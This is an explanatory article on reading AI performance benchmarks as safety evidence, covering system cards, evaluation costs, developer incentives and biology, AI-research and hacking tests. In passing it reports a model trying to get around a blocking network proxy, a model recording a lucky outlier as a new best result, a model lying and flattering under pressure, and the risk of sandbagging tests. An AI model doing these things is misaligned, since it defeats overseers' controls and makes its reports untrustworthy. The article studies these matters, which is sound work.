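# Using Performance Benchmarks as AI Safety Evaluations

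## What does it mean to use a performance benchmark as a safety evaluation?

A performance benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare how well their models do something useful, such as writing code or answering science questions. A safety evaluation is a test whose result informs a judgement about whether a model could cause harm. Developers usually report the two separately, but they can also use the results of a single test run both as a measure of performance and as evidence about risk. This is called a dual-purpose evaluation. Much of the interest in dual-purpose evaluations comes from their low cost. Companies already run performance benchmarks to guide training and advertise their models, while safety tests that need specialists or human volunteers cost extra.

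Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a technical document that accompanies the model, gives an example. In one task, the model must speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Sonnet 5's best attempt ran about 285 times as fast as the original. A customer with large computing bills would see that as a sign of quality, and the card presents Sonnet 5 as a model for coding and everyday professional work. But the card reports the kernel score in its chapter on catastrophic risk, which counts a 200-fold speed-up as eight hours of human effort and a 300-fold speed-up as forty. Anthropic uses the score there as evidence about whether the model could automate AI research, which the company fears could speed up progress enough to threaten international security.

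Anthropic did not settle that question from the score alone. It had already judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of its threshold for automated research, and Mythos 5 had achieved a 431-fold speed-up. Since Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test, Anthropic applied the same judgement to Sonnet 5. It had based that judgement on other evidence, because it had not seen AI double the pace of its progress for a sustained period and did not think Mythos 5 was close to replacing its senior researchers. Anthropic therefore used the benchmarks to rank the two models, and relied on a more laborious assessment of Mythos 5 to conclude that both fell short of the threshold.

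In November 2026, a stronger model's capabilities were again read in two ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) told customers that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding". The independent evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on a task about training a small language model faster, along with information from Anthropic. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but it was uncertain.

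### The basic terms

MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each, is a typical performance benchmark. The funder Open Philanthropy reserves the word "evaluation" for the whole process of measurement, including the test conditions, grading and reporting of results. The distinction matters because the same benchmark can produce different scores under different conditions.

*Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a safety evaluation that is very different from a benchmark. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only web search, then compare how far each group gets with steps towards making a pathogen. The difference is the model's uplift, which is how much it increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with the tools they already had.

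A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to serious harm. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks* (2023) gives offensive hacking and the manipulation of people through conversation as examples. Customers also pay for many of these abilities. The ability to find software flaws, for example, helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make a related point about chemistry, where the same skill supports tutoring and harm. They call performance benchmarks descriptive and safety benchmarks normative. GPT-5 outperforms the much older GPT-2, but someone may judge it worse because, unlike GPT-2, it is capable enough to help design a weapon. When a performance benchmark is used as a safety evaluation, the score still describes what the model can do, but someone also has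 to judge whether that result is good or bad for safety and justify the judgment.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Anthropic disclosed that during internal pilot use, Sonnet 5 occasionally tried to get around a network proxy that blocked certain websites. A coding score might indicate whether a model could get around such a proxy, but it doesn't indicate how often the model would try.

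A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking test results to decisions about training, security and release. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which such a framework, or a law, requires further tests or safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's framework covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company treats Sonnet 5 as if it had crossed that threshold, and so filters its traffic. These thresholds describe events in the world, so someone must decide which test score corresponds to them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the numbers go up and then the company decides, and asks what higher number would have triggered the next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision on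 that threshold but disputes its decision on automated research.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning used to bring out a model's full ability in a test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser. Sonnet 5 reached an average of 3.96 out of 16 milestones on its own, and 4.18 with an automatic prompt to keep going whenever it stopped early. The gap is small here, but an advertised score is meant to describe the product, while a risk assessor often wants to know the most that a determined misuser could get out of it. For its biological tests, Anthropic therefore included a version of Sonnet 5 without safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score from any version.

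In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) aim only to identify which models are more capable than others. They argue that ordinary tools are enough for this, provided every developer uses similar ones.

### The argument for dual-purpose evaluation

Stated as premises, the case runs as follows.

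1. Developers already run performance benchmarks.
2. Some of the scores carry information about risk.
3. Reading those scores for risk costs little.
4. So a safety rule built on them will meet less resistance than a rule that demands new tests.

All four statements are empirical. The last is a prediction, and it follows only if we assume that developers object mainly to the cost of testing. None of the four establishes how much risk is acceptable, so Hobbhahn and colleagues let the enforcement authority decide where to set their threshold.

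The least controversial part is that developers run benchmarks. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes "hill-climbing", in which a developer tests a model repeatedly during training and adjusts the design to raise the score. A JRC publication states that most providers run MMLU-Pro anyway, but it gives no count.

It is harder to say whether the scores indicate risk, and the answer probably varies with the risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats capability as a proxy for risk, and as a closer one than training compute, which some laws rely on. The Sonnet 5 card provides a little direct evidence. In its biological-weapons tests, the model performed roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5, which Anthropic found consistent with the model's results on ordinary life-science benchmarks. This evidence covers one model from one company,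 and agreement on how models rank is weaker evidence than agreement on how dangerous they are.

The main objection, raised by Vanschoren (2025) in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion to the JRC report, is that high capability does not amount to high risk, and a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous in a particular way. A general reasoning test might miss an ability to synthesise dangerous biological information that a targeted test would find. How directly the benchmark task relates to the harm seems to matter a good deal. A high score for speeding up a kernel needs little interpretation because the task is itself a piece of AI research, whereas answering general science exam questions is several steps removed from building a working weapon.

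JRC researchers suggest a rule of thumb that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run through a public interface, or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Anthropic skipped trials with human participants for Sonnet 5 because it considered them too resource-intensive for a model that did not advance the frontier. The developer's spending is only part of the total. Someone must also establish what a score implies about harm, and *Training Compute Thresholds* warns that an authority may have to run tests itself to verify what companies report. Published results might also expose a company's technical progress to its rivals.

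The prediction about resistance looks weakest. A developer may object less to a test than to its consequences. Under the EU AI Act, classification as a model with systemic risk brings extra testing and oversight, and Vanschoren describes the economic and operational consequences as substantial. A company could fight a free test that leads to this classification as hard as it would fight an expensive one. It would also have a motive to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that a poor score on a famous benchmark puts off customers, which is reasonable as long as customers look at the same benchmark as the regulator.

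### Four uses of a performance score

Using a benchmark for safety can mean different things. The simplest is to take an existing score as evidence about safety without changing the benchmark. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes a period when models did so badly on evaluations that the results served as an implicit safety case, an argument that release was safe enough. The reasoning is that a model that cannot do a necessary part of a harmful task, even with good elicitation, cannot do the whole task. A high score is weaker evidence that the model can do the whole task, because it may still be unable to do the other parts.

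This argument has weakened as models have become more capable. Anthropic no longer regards its automated research tasks as critical to its threshold decisions, since recent frontier models pass the highest human-effort mark on all but one of them. In the remaining task, the model has to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Sonnet 5 passed 76.1% of that task's complex tests, below the 90% mark.

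Once a model is clearly capable, assessors need other kinds of evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) sorts evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Capability benchmarks and software engineering tests help assess whether a model has the means to misbehave. Evidence of motive would come from observed misconduct and from tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and evidence of opportunity would come from the model's permissions and how it is monitored.

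A benchmark used as a screening test only has to identify which models need more expensive tests. Vanschoren recommends reserving expensive safety evaluations for models that exceed a capability threshold or will work in high-risk settings, and Anthropic followed much the same reasoning with Sonnet 5. False alarms are tolerable because they lead only to some further testing, but missing a dangerous model is a serious failure. Evidence that scores and risk correlate on average is therefore not enough to validate a screening test.

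Developers and regulators can also combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, called a capability index. The JRC paper proposes one for the EU, and Anthropic maintains one for its own models, though it did not compile it for Sonnet 5. An index depends less on the quirks of any single test, but it can hide a model's result on the one skill that matters. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves note that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities.

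In the remaining use, the evaluator changes the test by adding a safety measurement to a task that measures useful work. The same exercise then shows whether the model did the job and whether it did damage along the way. This is the only one of the four uses in which the evaluator observes propensity directly. *Risky-Bench* (2026) explains the appeal by noting that most safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) use standalone scenarios, which limits what they can reveal about risks that arise during long, ordinary tasks.

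Two recent benchmarks measure safety and capability together. *HarnessRisk* (2026) ran 128 cases three times each on 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. It reports both usefulness on harmless tasks and the share of attacks that succeed. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) has 212 risky coding-agent tasks, with programs that check afterwards what the agent did. Paired "capability twin" tasks test whether the agent is competent at the workflow, so that an agent that causes no harm only because it can't do the job isn't mistaken for a careful one. Across 86,496 trials, agents of similar competence differed markedly in safety, and agents that explicitly recognised a risk sometimes went ahead anyway.

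Both projects started from safety and added a measure of performance. Attaching harm checks to the benchmarks developers already favour would start from performance and add safety, and someone would have to write the checks. The claim that dual-purpose evaluation takes little extra work is therefore much weaker here than when evaluators only read an existing score.

### Where the idea comes from

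No single person clearly originated the use of performance benchmarks as safety evaluations. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* contained most of the idea in October 2023: benchmarks take few enough resources to run often, developers use them to guide design, and they also inform responsible decisions. In May 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* proposed that regulators first filter models by training compute and then apply capability thresholds. In 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* still found little work that connected benchmarks to risk assessment.

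The JRC report of October 2025 makes the economic argument most plainly. Its method only requires running a model on benchmarks, and "model developers typically do this anyway". The report gives the opinion of three outside experts, not the Commission's position. It claims only that the method identifies highly capable models, and leaves outside its scope whether the method is suitable for classifying models as systemic risks.

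Two related proposals use some of the same vocabulary, but neither uses a performance score as evidence about risk. *Race to the top benchmarks for AI safety* calls for new benchmarks of safety itself, and *Making benchmarks outputs directly useful for AI safety* proposes having models solve problems useful to safety researchers while being tested.

In *Shivam's Shortform*, an undated LessWrong post, Shivam wants researchers to prove that capability benchmarks and risk benchmarks are equivalent, so that a model which passes a capability mark automatically enters a higher safety level. Shivam fairly complains that a company can claim in one report that its model has the skill of a PhD scientist, and in another that the model adds no more to weapons risk than an internet search. But equivalence is too much to ask, at least for propensity, given how far equally competent agents diverged in *V3AST-Bench*.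 For a dangerous capability that consists largely of ordinary skill, a weaker link between the benchmarks might be enough to show that the two reports cannot both be right.

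## Why do developers run performance benchmarks more readily than safety tests?

The case for dual-purpose evaluation starts from the claim that developers run performance benchmarks anyway and give safety tests less attention. The clearest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Its chapter on responsible AI compares what developers published about seven prominent models from 2025. One table lists nine performance benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software). The other lists nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities, including BBQ (social bias), Cybench (hacking challenges) and WMDP (knowledge useful for building weapons).

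| Model | Performance benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

So 58 of the 63 cells in the safety table are empty. The two previous editions of the index found a similar gap.

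Some of those cells should not be empty. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, a test in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword. All three are on the index's list, and adding them brings the total to 8 of 63. The index is also stricter about variants in one table than in the other. It counts MMLU-Pro and a multilingual version as MMLU, but leaves out Gemini 3's result on SimpleQA Verified, a variant of the factual quiz SimpleQA, although Google's launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, advertised a score of 72.1%. After these corrections, performance results are still about four times as common as safety results, though xAI has more entries for safety than for performance.

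A larger survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), found something similar for a different set of harms. It examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, but not dangerous capabilities such as those relevant to biological weapons. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously.

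### What an empty cell can mean

The index includes only what developers publish. An empty cell may mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it but did not publish the result, or used its own test to examine the same risk.

Outsiders can rarely be sure that a developer skipped a test. We know that Anthropic ran no human trials on Sonnet 5 only because the company disclosed it.

Developers sometimes disclose that they ran safety tests only after someone complains that no results were published. In July 2025, xAI was criticized for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, replied that it had run dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated about a month after that story. Google drew a similar complaint when it upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the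 model for hard reasoning problems, and announced impressive benchmark scores without safety results. Google then said it had run tests, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

Private tests probably account for many of the other empty cells. Gemini 3 Pro's column in the safety table is blank, yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks from that model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives results for "some of the internal safety evaluations". BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, estimates that about half the evaluations in major model releases concern dangerous capabilities, though it gives no count. Private tests may also explain why this estimate is more favourable than the index.

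Nobody else can check a private test. xAI uses an internal dataset in six languages to measure how often a model answers harmful requests. In the Grok 4.1 card, the company admitted an error in its earlier cards, for which it had run only the English prompts. Outsiders had little chance of noticing this without the dataset.

A cheaper safety test might help if a company skips testing because of the expense, but it won't help if the company already runs the test and doesn't publish the result.

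### What developers gain from a score

Performance benchmarks help developers while they are still building a model, well before they have results to advertise. Engineers test the model repeatedly to see whether changes to the training data or method improved it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an extreme case. The research group EleutherAI released 154 snapshots of each of 16 models for studying how models change during training, and later researchers noted that testing all the snapshots could cost more than the initial training. Developers can also use a scoring rule as a training signal, as BlueDot Impact points out. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours whatever earned a high score, so a developer with a good benchmark has already done most of the work of building such a training task.

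Some safety tests can guide training in the same way. xAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and can measure refusals automatically. A trial with human volunteers is far too slow to guide training.

Once the model is finished, the same scores help to sell it. When Google announced Gemini 3, it cited the model's top score on the LMArena leaderboard near the start and said that the model beat its predecessor on every major benchmark. It isn't clear whether customers believe such claims. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. Most were comfortable comparing models by their scores, but those in product and policy work often found scores inadequate for a final decision. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score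 didn't guarantee deployment. Developers therefore have a reason to publish scores even if customers are sceptical, since customers may never try a model whose scores are poor or missing.

Investors presumably care about a lead over rivals too, though there is less direct evidence for this. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that even alarming results can help a company, because a model that could assist with a cyberattack is evidently powerful. If so, developers have some commercial reason to test for dangerous capabilities. They have much less reason to test a model's propensity to misbehave. Leicht thinks a headline about a model misbehaving is almost as effective when the misbehavior occurs in 1% of cases as in 50%, so a company that greatly reduces the rate may get little credit.

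Propensity tests can produce unfavorable results, as they did for Grok 4.1. xAI's model card included MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Grok 4 had lied on 43% of them, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 lied on 49% and 46%. The rate of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion, rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the release under a headline about the model's drift into sycophancy. It would not have had these figures to report if xAI had published only its strong results for emotional intelligence and creative writing.

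Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's discussion of the Deep Think release, said companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while companies that do nothing get a free pass, which he called "really bad incentives". This slightly overstates the problem, since Google and xAI both drew criticism for their silence. But a published failure invites more specific criticism than a missing report, because it gives a rival or journalist a number to quote. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave social-impact disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped with product adoption or legal compliance.

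### What safety tests cost

Money is not a simple explanation, although the most informative safety tests are expensive. In 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices, gave some of them AI models and the others only the internet, and watched them attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to one organiser's account published by METR (2026), and needed four people's full attention for more than a year.

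But biology benchmarks are also expensive to create. The same account estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. The difference is that a developer can rerun a finished benchmark on each new model for little extra money. This advantage fades, though, because models have beaten most such benchmarks within months, and the benchmarks are then of little use for judging whether a model is still below expert level.

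Performance benchmarks can also be expensive to run. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $14,000 each. Unsuccessful attempts accounted for 62% of the cost. Hugging Face lists prices of about $5,500 for one run of OpenAI's MLE-bench, in which a model enters 75 machine-learning competitions, and $9,500 for OpenAI's PaperBench, in which it tries to reproduce 20 research papers. All three exceed the $1,000 limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for a benchmark in a regulatory test.

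Multiple-choice tests are easier to shrink than tests of agents. Researchers have cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Removing more than about half to two-thirds of the tasks from an agent test makes its ranking of models unreliable, and there is no general way to shrink tests that involve training a model. This is a drawback for dual-purpose evaluation, because the benchmarks most like real AI research are also among the most expensive.

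Developers can still afford such trials. Hugging Face cites training costs of $50 million to $100 million for a leading model, so the Active Site trial would cost roughly 2 to 4% as much as one training run. METR's author thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of people able to run them, and that companies could pool the cost. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to an existing trial is relatively cheap.

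Lack of time is a harder obstacle, because companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. Four frontier models came out while Active Site was running its study. One proposal from METR is therefore to run trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, and use the results to check the benchmarks that companies run in between. This would work only where a company can still tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

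Outside testers also need the developer's permission. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers in July 2026 had days to study a model instead of the weeks they once had, and they often shared a single connection with capped use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that since companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A company can fix all of this at little direct expense, but giving testers more time may delay the launch.

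Some tests also need dangerous material. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

A full outside audit covers the company's security and how it makes decisions, as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to a model's internals, training process and governance records, as well as interviews with staff. It also notes that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. This means that even a company that pays for an assessment keeps some control over whether it produces bad news.

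Cost helps explain why developers seldom run human trials, but not why they leave out WMDP, a multiple-choice test that is easy to run. Weak commercial benefit, the risk of embarrassment and a preference for private tests seem more likely reasons for that omission.

### Do the people who write safety benchmarks use them?

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines that preference through interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four then working in industry and one in academia. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers asked what the benchmarks were for, how the participants used them and how they kept them up to date, then coded the transcripts for common themes.

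The participants thought that safety benchmarks could measure progress, compare companies and hold developers accountable. But they said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety work. Those in industry relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), records of real use and user feedback. One dismissed safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, and another worried that they gave developers a false sense of safety.

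The participants also knew little about whether anyone else used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether developers had adopted it, and so lost the incentive to improve it. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. That person assumed models would soon learn any public question in training, and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date.

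We cannot tell how common this is from five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts. They also worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, where even experts disagree about what counts as harm. One participant had to organise repeated training sessions and group discussions to get clinicians to agree on their ratings. A hacking challenge has a clearer right answer, so published tests of dangerous capabilities may be more useful to a company than published tests of bias.

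There is some evidence that they are. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on WMDP, VCT and several other public biology benchmarks, and found that it matched or beat the human baselines on knowledge and troubleshooting. In response, xAI introduced filters for dangerous biology and chemistry requests. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* again includes WMDP and VCT alongside tests that xAI wrote itself.

The interviews only partly support a proposal built on published benchmarks. They support starting with tests that developers already run, since publishing a new safety benchmark does not mean that anyone will use it. But participants complained that published tests are too far removed from how people use a product, and a performance benchmark may be just as far removed. Hardy and colleagues found that product teams, too, often built internal tests to fill this gap. A regulator who collects published scores may therefore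 get numbers that companies use for advertising but not for their own safety decisions. The regulator could still use the scores to compare companies, which private tests do not allow. Those comparisons could be enough for choosing which models to examine further, but they are a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

### Building tests that companies want to win

One could write safety-relevant tests and try to make them popular, instead of looking for safety evidence in benchmarks that are already popular. BlueDot Impact proposes this for what it calls beneficial capabilities. A model might earn a score for helping with safety research, defending a computer network, speeding up vaccine development or spotting coordinated disinformation.

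To find suitable tasks, BlueDot suggests asking a model to reproduce a finished safety project and noting where it gets stuck. Safety researchers can also spend a couple of weeks logging every time an AI tool fails them. The test writer then breaks the work into steps, chooses the most important ones and writes a scoring rule for each.

BlueDot advises test authors to encourage adoption by making a test quick to set up and helping companies run it. They could also sell the test, because companies pay for tasks they can use in reinforcement learning. A developer that buys 100 of these tasks will train on them, so the test improves the model as well as measuring it.

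Factual accuracy is the best existing example of a safety-relevant quality that companies compete on. Google DeepMind (2025) built a set of factuality tests called FACTS and announced that Gemini 3 Pro led it with 68.8%. Customers want correct answers, so doing well on this safety measure also helps sell the model. A company coming first on a test it wrote is an obvious concern, though the score leaves room for improvement.

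The approach has an advantage over reading existing scores because the author can choose a task that bears directly on safety. But it takes longer, and the benchmark developer who never heard whether anyone had adopted their work suggests that many such tests will go unused. More importantly, a test of beneficial capabilities could show that a model is good at repairing software flaws, but not whether it is too dangerous to release. BlueDot itself warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". It counts better Python programming as a general capability, but skill with TransformerLens, a tool for studying the inside of a model, as a contribution to safety.

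The two strategies could work together. The new tests would encourage useful skills, and the existing benchmarks would provide evidence about risk. But neither strategy gives developers much reason to measure how often a model lies or ignores its instructions, unless customers start to choose models on that basis.

### Running a test, publishing it and acting on it

A developer may have a commercial reason to run a benchmark but not to publish the result. Even in the AI Index's performance table, 27 of the 63 cells are empty. Meta and Mistral each reported only three of the nine benchmarks, and Grok 4.1 has no reported results, so all seven models can't be compared on any benchmark. Developers may have run many of the missing tests and published only the scores that suited them. A disclosure rule could address this, although a company may want a high score less if it expects one to bring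 new obligations.

Publishing results does not oblige a company to act on them. xAI added filters in response to the biology results, but its response to the honesty results was weaker. It says that it trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and that this reduced lying, yet it released both versions of the model with a higher rate of lying than Grok 4.

Leicht argues that this kind of outcome does lasting damage, because each time a company publishes a worrying result, releases the model anyway and no disaster follows, the next warning becomes easier to dismiss. Leicht proposes that someone, not necessarily the tester, attach a recommendation to the results, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and state whether a result is a concern about the current model or only about where the technology is heading.

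## Which performance benchmarks already inform safety decisions?

AI companies have used at least five well-known performance benchmarks as evidence in safety decisions. They used GPQA and LAB-Bench to judge whether a model could help with biological weapons, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench to judge whether it could automate AI research, and Cybench to judge whether it could hack. Companies mainly used low scores, to argue that a model was too weak to be dangerous. Models then improved so quickly that this argument stopped working within about two years.

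### Biology

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them in 2023 so that a clever non-specialist could not easily find the answers with a search engine. A biology question might describe an experiment and ask which of four explanations fits the result. The purpose of GPQA was to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Specialists who checked the questions in their own field got about 65% right.

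The research group FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024 to measure how useful AI could be as a biology laboratory assistant. Its questions cover practical work such as reading figures, searching databases and planning experiments with DNA. In one part, the model reads a laboratory procedure containing an error and must choose the change that would fix it.

Transformer reported that Anthropic used GPQA, and OpenAI used both GPQA and LAB-Bench, to assess biological capabilities, although neither benchmark was about weapons. The companies reasoned that a model that did badly on biology questions could hardly guide someone through making a pathogen. The benchmarks had no score at which a model counted as dangerous, so the natural comparison was with human experts. Models reached human level on GPQA within a year of its release. On LAB-Bench's error-fixing questions, OpenAI's o1-preview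 scored 75% two months after the benchmark came out, while experts with internet access scored about 79%.

Developers have since turned to more specialised tests with stated thresholds. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a score on the virology test VCT as notable if it matched the experts' average of 22.1%. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 48.3%. The threshold was 0.80 out of 1 on two longer tasks, in which the model plans how to obtain a pathogen. Mythos Preview passed it on both, though narrowly on one.

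One of the newer tests began as a measure of useful skill. Since 2018, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics has given a design challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Participants receive RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences, and then design new ones that should score highly. Anthropic gives its models the same challenge and set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human results and the best human result. Mythos Preview's average passed the first but not the second. Anthropic calls the challenge an early indicator of whether a model can design new biological sequences, which could go into medicines or toxins. It considers the skill tested necessary for such design but not sufficient.

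### AI research and development

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a bug report, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. MLE-bench contains 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. The tested model might have to train another model to sort medical images by diagnosis, for example. The tested model's score is the share of contests in which its entry would have won a medal.

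Both have closer ties to safety than GPQA or LAB-Bench. OpenAI published them in 2024 and used them in its safety framework to judge how far a model could work on its own. OpenAI had adapted SWE-bench Verified partly for safety, but it then became a popular performance benchmark, and its scores became a standard part of product announcements. This is the reverse of what happened in biology.

The safety argument was that a model that can't repair ordinary software or train an ordinary model can't take over the work of AI researchers. OpenAI's framework defined its risk levels in words and did not tie them to a score on either benchmark. In its 2025 system cards, Anthropic did set a threshold of solving more than half of the SWE-bench Verified problems that programmers expected to take more than an hour.

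Anthropic also wrote its own research tasks, including the kernel task on which it later tested Claude Sonnet 5, and set thresholds that it equated with hours of human work. Mythos Preview far exceeded most of these thresholds. It sped up the kernel 399-fold, beyond the threshold for forty hours of work. It also sped up language model training 52-fold, while Anthropic equated a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of work. Anthropic had stopped running the tasks by September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

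The evidence that replaced them is more subjective. For Mythos Preview, and later for Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not do so.

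Anthropic also described a few of the model's failures, including one in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. The model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in search of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. The kernel task involves similar work, so an excellent score there evidently did not guarantee sound research habits.

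Outside testers got a more impressive result when they gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to discover. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer might have needed several days to a week to find and test the same four. But unlike many research problems, this one was well defined and gave quick feedback.

### Hacking

Security specialists train and compete in capture-the-flag contests. The organisers plant a weakness in a program or website, and whoever exploits it finds a hidden string of characters called the flag. Players submit the flag as proof, which a computer can check. Cybench collects 40 of these puzzles from four competitions. When it appeared in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them without hints.

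Anthropic tested Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench puzzles, which contain planted weaknesses, and the model solved every puzzle every time. A developer can therefore no longer argue that such a model is unlikely to break into a well-defended network because it fails at these puzzles. Anthropic did not set a Cybench score that would count as dangerous, and it judged that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models.

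Anthropic turned to tests on real software. In CyberGym, a model must find 1,507 known flaws in open-source projects from a rough description of each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of them, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. In another test, the model is given crashes in Firefox 147 and must turn one into an attack that runs its own code. Testers removed some of the browser's defences, so success does not mean that the model could attack an ordinary Firefox user. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, but it still outperformed its predecessors when Anthropic removed those bugs from the test.

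Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. This was the most important evidence, and it did not come from a benchmark. The company said its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model.

Governments face the same shortage of useful tests. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), policymakers and corporate security teams risked having no clear way to predict what new models could do. US federal agencies had until August 1 to establish a classified process for testing new models.

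### What is left in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's cards show most clearly what became of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Danger it was used to assess | Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Biological weapons | In the performance chapter | No section |
| LAB-Bench | Biological weapons | Figure-reading part only, in the performance chapter | No section |
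| SWE-bench Verified | Automated AI research | In the performance chapter | No section |
| MLE-bench | Automated AI research | No section | No section |
| Cybench | Hacking | In the hacking chapter, but judged uninformative | No section |

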